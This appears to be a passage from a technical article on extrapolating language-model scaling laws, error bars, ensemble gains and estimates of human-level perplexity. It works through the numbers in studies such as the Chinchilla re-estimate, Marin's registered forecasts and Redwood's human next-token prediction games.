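Williams and colleagues' networks allow a small test of this kind. The earlier power law in perplexity, fitted to three of them, predicted 41.6 for the network with 4,096 units, where the measured perplexity was 42.4. Fitted to the same three networks, the straight line predicts 41.1, the power law in loss 41.7 and the curve with a floor 42.0. The curve with a floor came closest, but all four predictions were too low, and they differ by less than a point. One doubling beyond the data is too short a test to separate the curves. For the LSTMs, the predictions spread over more than four points after two doublings.

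Leaving out the floor can cause a serious error with larger models. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor, fitted to small Pythia transformers, predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the model with 12 billion parameters, which makes the predicted perplexity about 39% too low. Adding a floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22.0% to 5.9% on one version of Pythia, and from 22.1% to 10.2% on another version trained on text with duplicates removed. The remaining errors are still large for a perplexity forecast.

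A held-out test mainly supports extrapolations that go about as far beyond the fitted data as the test does. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* also splits the Chinchilla runs, using 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters for the fit and 24 larger ones for the test. The largest have about 16 billion parameters, so the test reaches only about four times the size of the largest fitted models. The widths of the fitted LSTMs also span only a factor of about four, but reaching a perplexity of 12 on the power law would require a network about 4,000 times as wide as the widest of them.

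### Error bars

The usual way to resample is the bootstrap. The forecaster draws n models at random from a set of n, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. The forecaster refits the curve to this sample and repeats the process, often thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty from a limited sample.

Resampling three LSTMs with replacement gives only 27 possible draws, and three of these repeat a single network and give no line. Across the others, the power law in perplexity predicts between 34.1 and 35.9 at 8,192 units. This range excludes both measured scores and the predictions of two of the other curves, because resampling cannot show that the curve has the wrong shape or that the larger models follow a different recipe. A more realistic forecast from these three networks is a perplexity of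 about 33 to 38 at 8,192 units. Estimates of the width needed for a perplexity of 12 start at 136,000 units, and at the other extreme no width is enough.

Error bars can also be wrong in much larger studies. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI re-estimated Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. They did not have the original losses, so they reconstructed them from a published graph that showed each model's size and computation by the position of a dot and its loss by the dot's color. The color scale limited the precision to about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 runs and left out five that had unusually high losses and very little training text.

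| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| Parameter exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The standard errors come from 4,000 bootstrap samples. The perplexity floor rises from 5.4 to 6.2, with a 95% range of roughly 5.8 to 6.5. This range is valid only if the formula is right, and it describes the limit for this family of models and this text.

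The original fit went wrong because the program searching for the best constants stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that they triggered its stopping rule. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The published constants were also rounded, and rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

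Stopping early also made the error bars far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to computation. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, and calculated that a range as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs. Unlike the original formula, their fit agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, giving an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale.

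Putting some model sizes into both formulas, with the unrounded constants, shows how little a good fit within the data can reveal about the floor:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.744 | 1.844 |

The formulas agree almost perfectly for a model in the middle of the fitted range. For the largest model in the table, they differ by 0.10 nats, or about 10% in perplexity, and the floor makes up most of the loss they predict.

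### Fitting choices

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided scores or saved models. Only 13 trained a model above 2 billion parameters, and most did not report a meaningful check of their law.

To see how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues fitted many scaling laws to three sets of models: the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, another team's models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and their own with 12 million to 1 billion. They changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting laws, mainly by the balance of parameters and training text each recommended.

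- **Learning rate.** Using one rate for every model instead of finding the best rate for each gave very different laws. The best rate for their smallest models was four times the best rate for their largest.
- **Range of models.** Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters shifted the recommended balance considerably. Fits restricted to runs with fewer than 18 tokens per parameter also tended to recommend fewer than 18 for large models, and fits restricted to runs with more than 22 recommended more than 22.
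- **Counting parameters.** On the other team's models, leaving out the word tables produced a law that diverged more and more from the original at larger scales.
- **Starting values.** A fitting program begins with guesses for the constants and improves them step by step, so it can settle on a solution that is only locally the best. On the Chinchilla data, starting from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants led back to nearly the same constants, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit.
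- **Measure of error.** Changing how the program penalizes misses mattered somewhat less, but the recommended amounts of text still covered a wide range.

Some formulas were hard to fit. When fitted, Kaplan and colleagues' formula consistently gave a single data point as the optimal amount of training data. Li and colleagues think this may be partly because the original paper gives few details of its fitting procedure. Predicted loss may change less than these shifts in the recommended balance suggest, since models near the best balance usually have similar losses.

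Sources also disagree about whether to include measurements from partway through training. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that they greatly improve the fit, and that a model's final loss can usually be predicted about a third of the way through its run. The study drew on 485 pretrained models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, according to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*. Li and colleagues found that such measurements only sometimes made fits more stable. They are riskiest to include when the learning rate is still high, as it was in many of Kaplan and colleagues' runs.

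Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many factors of ten a scaling law can safely extend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly describes large runs as difficult to predict from small ones.

### Forecasts of real training runs

Developers have nevertheless made some accurate forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one for GPT-4, which was then the company's largest model. OpenAI trained much smaller models with the same methods and fitted a power law in computation with a floor:

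loss = a × computation^b + c

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from small models, the largest of which apparently used about a ten-thousandth as much computation. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which the company had kept out of the training data. The report's text gives no numerical error for the forecast and does not disclose GPT-4's size or total computation. OpenAI published the forecast only after the run had finished, so outsiders could not have known about it if it had failed. But OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably as models grew, so the forecast is still strong evidence that a carefully controlled curve can extend a long way.

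In 2026, Marin, a project that develops language models in public, ran a more open test. Its *About Delphi* describes a family of transformers with training budgets starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Marin registered a forecast for the largest model, with 25 billion parameters and a budget of 10²³ operations, before knowing the result. The forecast extended 300-fold beyond the fitted models and was within 0.2% of the final loss. At a loss of 2.5 nats, a 0.2% error would be 0.005 nats, or half a percent in perplexity.

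Marin's fitted budgets spanned roughly a factor of 100, and its forecast extended beyond them by only slightly more than that factor. The training recipe also lowered the learning rate in longer runs, in proportion to the number of tokens to the power −0.3. This rule alone reduced the learning rate by about four-fifths between a reference run of 2.5 billion tokens and the final run of 628 billion. Without this rule, the larger models could have deviated from the curve for the same reason as Metz's wide networks.

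Marin also forecast a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This model has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, and the same budget of 10²³ operations. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team registered the forecast at launch, and according to the headline, the run's loss was lower. Although a lower loss is better for the developer, it counts as a forecast error just as much as a loss that is too high by the same amount.

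Predictions were less accurate in a test with more varied training conditions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula to small models and applied it to models with 2 to 20 times as many parameters, some of them trained on the same text up to 64 times. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, compared with 5% on the models in the fit. The paper describes this as a clean transfer across scales, and it may be accurate enough for deciding how much text to collect. But at a loss of 2.5 nats, an 8% error is 0.2 nats, or roughly 20% in perplexity.

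The form of the curve is probably not the only reason for the difference. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) predicted the losses of five models trained after the fit, with an average error of 0.26% and a largest error of 0.66%. The fit used 136 combinations of model size and computation, and the researchers searched for a good learning rate for each. The accurate forecasts all came from teams that controlled how both the small and the large models were trained. Someone fitting a curve to published results has no such control. In the 2016 LSTMs with 8,192 units, turning on dropout changed the score by more than the difference between any two of the four curves' predictions.

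## Adding the gain from ensembles

In 2016, Jozefowicz and colleagues reached their lowest perplexity, 23.7, with an ensemble rather than a wider LSTM. The ensemble averaged the probabilities that ten LSTMs and one older kind of model, all trained separately, gave each possible next word. Their best single network scored 30.0. A forecaster who fits curves to single models has to decide how much extra width would produce the same gain, and how often to count it.

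### Why averaging lowers the loss

Suppose a text has two words to predict. The table shows the probabilities that two made-up models give to the words that actually come next.

| | First word | Second word | Loss (nats per word) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.609 | 5 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.609 | 5 |
| Average of A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 |

The average beats both models because raising a low probability reduces the loss more than lowering a high one by the same amount increases it. Going from 0.10 to 0.25 on one word reduces the loss by 0.92 nats, while going from 0.40 to 0.25 on the other increases it by only 0.47.

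Jensen's inequality turns this into a general rule. It applies to any convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upward, and the negative logarithm is convex. If K models give the next word the probabilities p₁ to p_K, then

−ln[(p₁ + … + p_K) / K] ≤ (−ln p₁ − … − ln p_K) / K

The left side is the ensemble's loss on that word and the right side is the members' mean loss. If m is the average of the members' probabilities p, then ln(p / m) ≤ p / m − 1 for every member, because ln x is never more than x − 1. The average of p / m − 1 over the members is zero, so the mean of ln p can't exceed ln m. The two sides are equal only where all members give the same probability. Since the inequality holds for every word, it also holds for the whole text. It holds for unequal weights too, provided the mean loss uses the same weights as the ensemble.

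The ensemble is therefore never worse than its members' mean loss, but it can be worse than its best member.

### Why members should make different mistakes

A third model, C, gives the two words probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10. Its perplexity is 4.47, so it is better than B. But C is a worse model to average with A, because both give the second word a low probability. Averaging A and C gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.10, and a perplexity of 4.71. That is worse than C alone, and much worse than the 4 from averaging A and B.

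Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derived how the gain depends on disagreement. Imagine training the same network many times from different random starting weights. For a given example, the copies give the correct answer an average probability μ, with variance σ². The expected loss of an ensemble of n copies is then approximately

loss = −ln μ + σ² / (2μ² n)

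Adding copies to the ensemble shrinks only the second term. If all copies gave the same probability, σ² would be zero and averaging them would gain nothing, however good they were.

The 2016 ensembles show the same effect.

| Model | Perplexity | Loss (nats) | Equivalent doublings of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single LSTM | 30.0 | 3.401 | |
| Ten LSTMs, equal weights | 26.3 | 3.270 | 1.2 |
| Ten LSTMs, fitted weights | 26.1 | 3.262 | 1.3 |
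| Ten LSTMs and a 5-gram model, equal weights | 25.3 | 3.231 | 1.6 |
| Ten LSTMs and a 5-gram model, fitted weights | 25.1 | 3.223 | 1.7 |
| Ten LSTMs and a sparse skip-gram model | 23.7 | 3.165 | 2.2 |

The best earlier ensemble had a perplexity of 41.0. Fitting the weights barely helped, but adding a 5-gram model lowered the ensemble's perplexity by a full point, even though that model's own perplexity is 67.6. If all eleven members have equal weight, a useless prediction from the 5-gram model raises the loss on a word by at most ln(11/10), or 0.095 nats, while a good one can lower it by far more. For example, if the LSTMs all give a word a probability of 0.01 and the 5-gram model gives it 0.5, the average is 0.055, which lowers the loss by 1.7 nats.

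Jozefowicz and colleagues also sorted the test words into 25 groups by frequency and found that their best LSTM beat the 5-gram model on average in every group. So the 5-gram model must help on particular words rather than on common or rare words as a group. They considered its contribution marginal. The skip-gram model, which uses sequences of earlier words with some words left out, helped more. A model of this type has a perplexity of 52.9 on its own.

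### What the gain is worth in width

The right-hand column uses the power law fitted earlier to the three narrow LSTMs, on which each doubling of the width lowers the loss by 0.107 nats:

doublings = ln(30.0 / ensemble perplexity) / 0.107

Lowering perplexity from 30.0 to 26.1 is a gain of 0.139 nats, equivalent to 1.3 doublings of the hidden-layer size, or a network about 2.5 times as wide. Lowering it from 30.0 to 23.7 is a gain of 0.236 nats, equivalent to 2.2 doublings, or a network about 4.6 times as wide.

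This conversion assumes that a slope measured between 512 and 2,048 units still holds above 8,192. If we use the slopes between 2,048 and 8,192 units, the ten LSTMs are worth 0.9 doublings when the wide network has dropout and 2.0 when it doesn't. For the ensemble with the skip-gram model, the range is 1.5 to 3.3. The curve with a loss floor levels off at a perplexity of 25.2, so no width would match 23.7. The starting point is also off the fitted line, because the network that scored 30.0 has two layers and builds its word vectors from letters.

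The 0.139 nats probably also understates the gain from averaging. It is the ensemble's improvement over the best single network, whereas Jensen's inequality compares the ensemble's loss with the members' mean loss, which the 2016 paper does not report. If that mean corresponded to a perplexity of 32, for example, averaging would have lowered the loss by 0.204 nats.

Ten networks of similar size take about ten times the computation of one to train and use. The best single-network results took three weeks on 32 graphics processors, or 672 processor-days, so ten such runs would take more than 18 processor-years. Widening an LSTM 2.5 times with the projection fixed takes only about 2.5 times the computation in the recurrent layer. If the power law held, a wider network would have reached a perplexity of 26.1 with less computation than an ensemble. But Jozefowicz and colleagues had already trained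 the largest networks that fit into a processor's memory. An ensemble avoids that limit because its members can train separately.

### Why the gain counts only once

According to the formula above, the loss that more members can still remove is proportional to 1/n. Two members therefore achieve half the possible gain, four achieve three quarters and ten achieve 90%.

Lobacheva and colleagues checked this on image classifiers, training dozens of copies of some networks. They fitted

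loss = c + b × n^a

where c is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble and b is the total possible gain. The exponent a came out slightly above −1, so the gains arrived a little more slowly than in theory. At an exponent of −0.8, ten members would achieve 84% of the total. Curves fitted to ensembles of up to four networks predicted larger ensembles well, with errors 10 to 100 times smaller than the loss itself. These results are for classifying small images, with an adjustment for overconfidence, so the exact exponent need not carry over to text.

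If the ten LSTMs of 2016 had already achieved 90% of the gain possible from ensembling, adding more similar LSTMs would lower the loss by at most another 0.015 nats, which would reduce the perplexity from 26.1 to about 25.7.

When extrapolating, it is easy to count the gain from an ensemble more than once. Suppose a forecaster starts from the single network at 30.0 and doubles its width twice. On the power law, perplexity falls to 24.2, and an ensemble of ten such networks might reach 21.1 if averaging again lowers perplexity by 13%. Taking off 13% at each doubling instead gives 18.3, which is too low because the first 13% already covers the whole gain from going from one member to ten. A second 13% would need a new source of disagreement among the members.

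Even the estimate of 21.1 depends on the assumption that wider networks gain as much from averaging as narrower ones. In one of the two designs that Lobacheva and colleagues tested, the total possible gain shrank as the networks grew. They suspected that their largest networks needed more regularization, but also mentioned that wider networks may disagree less. By contrast, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which disagreement between members accounted for a growing share of the loss above the floor as language models got larger.

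### Ensembles when text is scarce

An ensemble is most useful when its members have already trained on all the available text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed corpus and unlimited computation. They trained transformers with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on many passes over 200 million tokens of web text.

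With the usual weight decay, too many passes or too many parameters made the loss rise. Tuning the weight decay for each model size, up to about 30 times the usual value, fixed this. The loss then fell steadily as the model grew:

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, so 3.43 is the estimated lower limit on the loss of a single model of any size. They then kept each model at 300 million parameters and added members to the ensemble, each with its own random starting weights and order of training text. The gap between the loss and its limit again shrank roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of members, but the limit was lower. Three members were enough to bring the loss below 3.43.

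| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|
| One model, usual weight decay (best result) | 3.75 | 42.5 |
| One growing model, tuned weight decay (estimated limit) | 3.43 | 30.9 |
| Growing ensemble of 300-million-parameter models (estimated limit) | 3.34 | 28.2 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble (estimated limit) | 3.27 | 26.3 |
| Growing ensemble of growing models (estimated limit) | 3.17 | 23.8 |

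(These perplexities are per token on different text, so any resemblance to the 2016 scores is a coincidence.)

Tuning the members to work together lowered the ensemble's loss from 3.34 to 3.27, even though it made each member worse on its own. The best settings for a large ensemble had twice as many passes through the text and half as much weight decay as the best settings for a single model. One model trained that way had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for a model tuned to work alone. Kim and colleagues think members that overfit more may learn different things from the same text.

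They also expressed the gain as a saving in text. Their standard recipe, with the usual weight decay, would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit of 3.17. That number depends on two extrapolations. They estimated a limit for each of four model sizes from ensembles of up to five members, then fitted another curve through those limits. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. The saving was about as large with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but leading models train on trillions.

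Kim and colleagues averaged the models' logits, the scores before the softmax, instead of their probabilities. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each token and dividing by the sum Z of these means over the vocabulary, so that the results add up to 1. The proof changes slightly:

ensemble loss = members' mean loss + ln Z

A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, and the ordinary averages sum to 1, so Z is at most 1 and ln Z is at most 0. Averaging logits therefore can't give a higher loss than the members' mean either.

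### When one larger model is better

Work from 2026 mostly confirms the advantage of ensembles when text is scarce. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) trained models repeatedly on 100 million tokens, and ensembles of four had losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than the corresponding wider or deeper single models.

The result changes when each model is trained on an amount of text suited to its size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compares ensembles with larger single models that have the same total parameters or use the same total training computation. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with scale.

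Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, estimated where the balance tips. Their formula has separate terms for model size, number of passes and number of members. Treating an ensemble as one model with the members' combined parameters fit much worse, because a larger model overfits sooner while extra members usually reduce overfitting. With U different tokens, a second member becomes worthwhile once the training budget exceeds about

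1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 arithmetic operations

For 100 million tokens, that is 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a third member becomes worthwhile at about 7.6 × 10¹⁹. With a budget of 10²⁰ operations, the ensemble recipe reached a loss just under 3.20 nats, compared with 3.35 for the best result from an earlier recipe without ensembles or tuned settings.

They fitted this rule to corpora of 25 to 400 million tokens. Extended to 10 trillion tokens, it gives a threshold of about 7 × 10²⁸ operations. Training a 500-billion-parameter model on that much text once takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than 1/2,000 of the threshold. Extending the rule this far is reckless, but the result suggests that developers with plenty of text have little reason to train ensembles.

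Several ensemble members can come from the same training run. *q0* (2026) describes saving 128 snapshots from two long runs of a 1.8-billion-parameter transformer on 100 million tokens, with 256 passes in total, and combining the most useful ones. The ensemble's loss was 3.003 nats, which corresponds to about 12 times the data efficiency of the reference recipe in the Slowrun challenge, a competition for training on limited text. Increasing the total to 960 passes lowered the loss by only another 0.016 nats. Snapshots save training computation, but every snapshot in the final ensemble still has to run for each prediction.

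### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Distillation trains a single model to imitate the ensemble, so only one model has to run afterward. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters generate billions of tokens of text. They then trained a new model of the same size on one part real text to nine parts generated text.

| Model | Total parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model of this size | 300 million | 3.57 |
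| Ensemble of eight | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |
| Distilled model | 300 million | 3.36 |

The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and beat 3.43, the estimated limit for single models of any size trained only on the real text. It takes the same compute to run as any other model of its size, but more to train. The eight ensemble members each made 32 passes through the real text, and the distilled model processed the equivalent of another 160. The total of 416 passes is 26 times the 16 made by the best single model, and it excludes the compute used to generate text. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for fine-tuned models, where distillation roughly doubles the amount of optimization required.

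Kim and colleagues got some of the benefit of an ensemble without using one. They used a model with a loss of 3.71 to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mix of that text and real text. The new model reached a loss of 3.43. Without the real text, it reached only 4.07, which is worse than the first model. One theory is that the new model combines what the first model learned with what it learns from its own random start, as a two-member ensemble would.

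If so, the gains from self-distillation and ensembling should overlap, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that they do. An ensemble of self-distilled models had an estimated limit of 3.32, almost the same as the 3.31 for ordinary models. Rephrasing the training documents, by contrast, lowered the ensemble's limit by at least 0.12 nats. So a forecaster can't simply add up the gains that different papers report, even when each gain is real.

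### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model is a single model, although its many sub-networks, called experts, make it look like an ensemble. The experts train together to lower one shared loss. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts in a layer, and the model passes their combined output to the next layer. The experts don't give separate probabilities for the next word, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to them. Unlike an ensemble, which runs all its members on every token, a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its experts idle.

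Training the parts together may remove much of the useful disagreement between them. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly to improve their combined prediction, and the result beat a single model by only 0.02 nats. All ten ran on every token, unlike the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, and Kim and colleagues regard the question as open. When fitting a curve, a mixture-of-experts score should be grouped with the scores of single models of the same design, and both its total and active parameters should be recorded. An ensemble's score should be recorded with the number of members, and if the members' own scores are available, those should be fitted against width.

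## Turning a perplexity trend into a date for human-level prediction

To get a date from a perplexity curve, a forecaster needs a perplexity that counts as human level and an estimate of how fast models are approaching it. Researchers have measured human level in several ways and reached very different estimates. Small transformers had passed it by 2022 according to one measure, while the best scores on the One Billion Word Benchmark are still well short of it according to another.

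### The estimate of 12

The perplexity of 12 used as a target for the LSTM curves comes from Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*. They reasoned that a model as good as a person should be able to finish a sentence so well that readers take the result for human writing. Without asking people to predict words, they estimated how low such a model's perplexity would have to be.

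Twenty-four models were given the first eight words of 400 news sentences from the benchmark and wrote the rest by always choosing the most probable next word. Then 288 native English speakers rated the completed sentences and the originals from 0 (clearly unhuman) to 3 (clearly human). A model's score is the number of its sentences rated 3 divided by the number rated 0.

| Source of the sentence endings | Perplexity | Score |
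|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 73.7 | 0.60 |
| LSTM, 512 units | 63.2 | 1.36 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 45.3 | 2.39 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, no dropout | 37.5 | 2.60 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, 50% dropout | 35.9 | 1.54 |
| LSTM, two layers of 4,096 units | 33.6 | 3.51 |
| Original sentences | | 7.95 |

Shen and colleagues plotted the scores against the logarithm of perplexity, fitted a cubic curve, and extended it to 7.95, which it reaches at a perplexity of 12. The curve fits the 24 models well, but 12 is 1.03 nats below the best of them. A straight line through the 512-unit LSTM and the best model would reach 7.95 at a perplexity of about 9, and a power law through the same two would reach it at about 19.5. The scores also did not always improve as perplexity fell. Dropout lowered the perplexity of the 8,192-unit LSTM, but readers found its sentences much less convincing.

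The number 12 is not quite comparable to published benchmark scores, either, because Shen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 158,451 words instead of 793,471, removed sentences with colons or quotation marks, and scored only the words after the eighth.

They found support in a guessing experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. His lower estimate of 0.648 bits per character gives a perplexity of 11.8 per word, assuming 5.5 characters per word. But Shannon's full range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which corresponds to a perplexity of 10 to 142 per word.

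### Asking people for probabilities

In 2022, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared people and models directly. Their paper, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, describes two online games that used text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

In the first game, players saw the beginning of a page and guessed the next token. The website then revealed the right answer and asked for the following token. Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. On the same text, GPT-3 got 49% right. A transformer with 125 million parameters was more accurate than every player except one, who had made only 70 guesses. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each and scored between 26% and 32%, so a few hours of practice did not seem to help much.

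This game can't measure perplexity, because players give no probabilities. Nobody can write down probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, so the second game asked players to compare two tokens at a time. Let h(x) be the probability that a person gives to token x, and let x* be the token that actually comes next. Because all the probabilities add up to 1,

1 / h(x*) = sum over all tokens x of h(x) / h(x*)

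The ratios on the right are enough to calculate the person's loss, but there are still 50,000 of them. The team therefore drew a few alternatives at random from the smallest GPT-2, which gives each token a known probability g(x), and used

person's loss = GPT-2's loss + average of ln [mean of (h(x) / h(x*)) × (g(x*) / g(x))]

The mean is over the sampled tokens, and the average is over the different texts. If a person's probabilities are the same as GPT-2's, every product is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the two losses are equal. Because the tokens are sampled from GPT-2, players mostly compare plausible tokens, which affect the sum most.

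Having GPT-2 choose the alternative token also creates a problem, because players who know that a good model produced it may do best to answer 50% every time when asked which token is real. The team adjusted the rewards so that the best answer was the ratio of the player's own probabilities for the two tokens. Someone who gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and "a" a probability of 0.1 should answer 4 to 1, however GPT-2 chose the alternative.

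From 1,640 comparisons, the team estimated that people had a higher perplexity than every model they tested, including a two-layer toy transformer. The estimate is rough because it treats all players as if they shared one set of probabilities, and players could choose among only 11 ratios. Some also found the scoring hard to follow, and people are often bad at giving calibrated probabilities. These problems could make people look worse than they are, but the small number of sampled tokens usually makes the estimated loss too low, which makes them look better. The first game is the stronger evidence because it avoids most of these complications and also favors the models.

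### Why the answers conflict

A model can do well in Shen and colleagues' test with one believable ending, but low perplexity requires good probabilities for all the endings writers might choose. A person can finish "She put the cup on the" with "table" and no reader will object, but to predict the next word well, they would also have to know how often writers choose "counter", "desk" or "floor". Models learn such frequencies from billions of words, while people have little reason to. The smallest GPT-2 could therefore predict tokens better than people even though it wrote much worse.

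Some readers of the Redwood study objected that the players were beginners. The brain may predict language well without being able to report its predictions through a website, and years of practice might bring that ability out. Others replied that people call Go programs superhuman without asking whether the brain has a hidden skill at Go. That reply is fair if the question is who wins the prediction game, but less helpful if low perplexity is supposed to represent everything people can do with language.

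Betting is another way to get probabilities from people. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) describes a 1978 experiment by Thomas Cover and Roger King in which subjects divided their money among 27 possible next characters. A correct bet paid 27 to 1, so the growth of a subject's money measured how good the probabilities were. The result was about 1.3 bits per character, which at 5.5 characters per word is a perplexity of 142, about twelve times Shen and colleagues' estimate. The text was different, so the comparison is approximate, but it agrees with the Redwood finding that people are poor at this task.

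The forecast depends mostly on which perplexity counts as human level. If human level means predicting tokens as well as people do, models reached it some time ago and there is no date left to forecast. A perplexity threshold near 12 is instead about how convincing a model's writing is, and the link between the two depends on a curve fitted to models from 2017.

### Extending the benchmark's record

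Shen and colleagues also concluded that language models needed about 10 to 20 more years of research, which gives a date between 2027 and 2037, but they did not show how they calculated this.

A forecaster in 2016 could have drawn a line through the benchmark's best single-model scores. Perplexity had fallen from 51.3 in 2013 to 30.0 in 2016, or by 0.18 nats per year. Reaching 12 would require a further drop of 0.92 nats, which would take about five years at that rate, until 2021. The table shows the rate after 2016.

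| Period | Best perplexity at start and end | Fall in loss per year (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | 51.3 to 30.0 | 0.18 |
| 2016 to 2019 | 30.0 to 21.8 | 0.11 |
| 2019 to January 2022 | 21.8 to 20.25 | 0.02 |

At the last of these rates, perplexity would take about 21 more years to fall from 20.25 to 12, which moves the date to 2043. Part of the slowdown is probably because developers lost interest in the benchmark. They had moved on to training on web text, and OpenAI did not report a benchmark score for GPT-3. Papers With Code 2's *Language Modelling on One Billion Word*, a community list of results, has 21.5 from March 2021 and then nothing better until 20.09 in June 2024. The list is incomplete, since it has no entry at 20.25.

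The figure of 20.25 comes from a forecasting tournament. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word be* (2021) asked for the best perplexity as of 14 January 2022. Forecasters could answer between January and March 2021. A second Metaculus question asked the same for 14 February 2023. A third, *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on WikiText-103 be* (2021), asked for the best perplexity on that benchmark as of the same date.

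| Benchmark and date | Forecasters | Community median | Result | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word, January 2022 | 41 | 21.4 | 20.25 | 0.06 |
| One Billion Word, February 2023 | 36 | 21 | 20.25 | 0.04 |
| WikiText-103, February 2023 | 26 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 0.05 |

All three medians were too high, meaning the forecasters underestimated progress. The errors were small, but the record also fell only slightly. It stood at 21.5 in March 2021, so a median forecast of 21.4 implied almost no change. The record then did not move between the first two dates, although the forecasters had expected it to fall by another 0.4 points.

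Both 2023 questions, according to their titles, count only models that had no extra training data, while the title of the 2022 question sets no such limit. Excluding extra data makes the benchmark a cleaner test of methods, but leaves out much of what developers were doing to improve prediction. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, found no bias toward too much or too little progress across the whole tournament, but the result changed when it separated the questions by category.

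### Branwen's calculation from computing power

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made a different kind of forecast in an online discussion in 2020. He used a power law that OpenAI had fitted for GPT-3:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. (One of these is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) GPT-3 took 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. Branwen assumed that a person's loss would be about half of this, or 0.86. Solving for C gives

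C = (2.57 / 0.86)^(1 / 0.048) ≈ 8 × 10⁹

or about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. This takes 21 doublings. (Branwen used 22.) At the time, the computation in the largest training runs seemed to be doubling every 3.4 months, so the date was about six years away, around 2027. He thought this a little unlikely. He also estimated the cost another way. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, the larger model would cost some $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, it would fall to $1 billion by 2038.

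The weakest input is the human loss of 0.86. It seems to come from LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage. GPT-3's best perplexity there was 1.92, and Branwen guessed that people would be close to 1. The Redwood team points out that OpenAI gave no source for its human perplexity of about 1 to 2, and LAMBADA includes only passages whose last word people could guess. Even if the comparison carried over to web text, halving the perplexity would lower the loss by only 0.69 nats, whereas Branwen halved the loss itself. Subtracting 0.69 from 1.73 gives a target of 1.04 nats, which needs only about 45,000 times GPT-3's computation. At the same doubling rate, that moves the date to about 2025.

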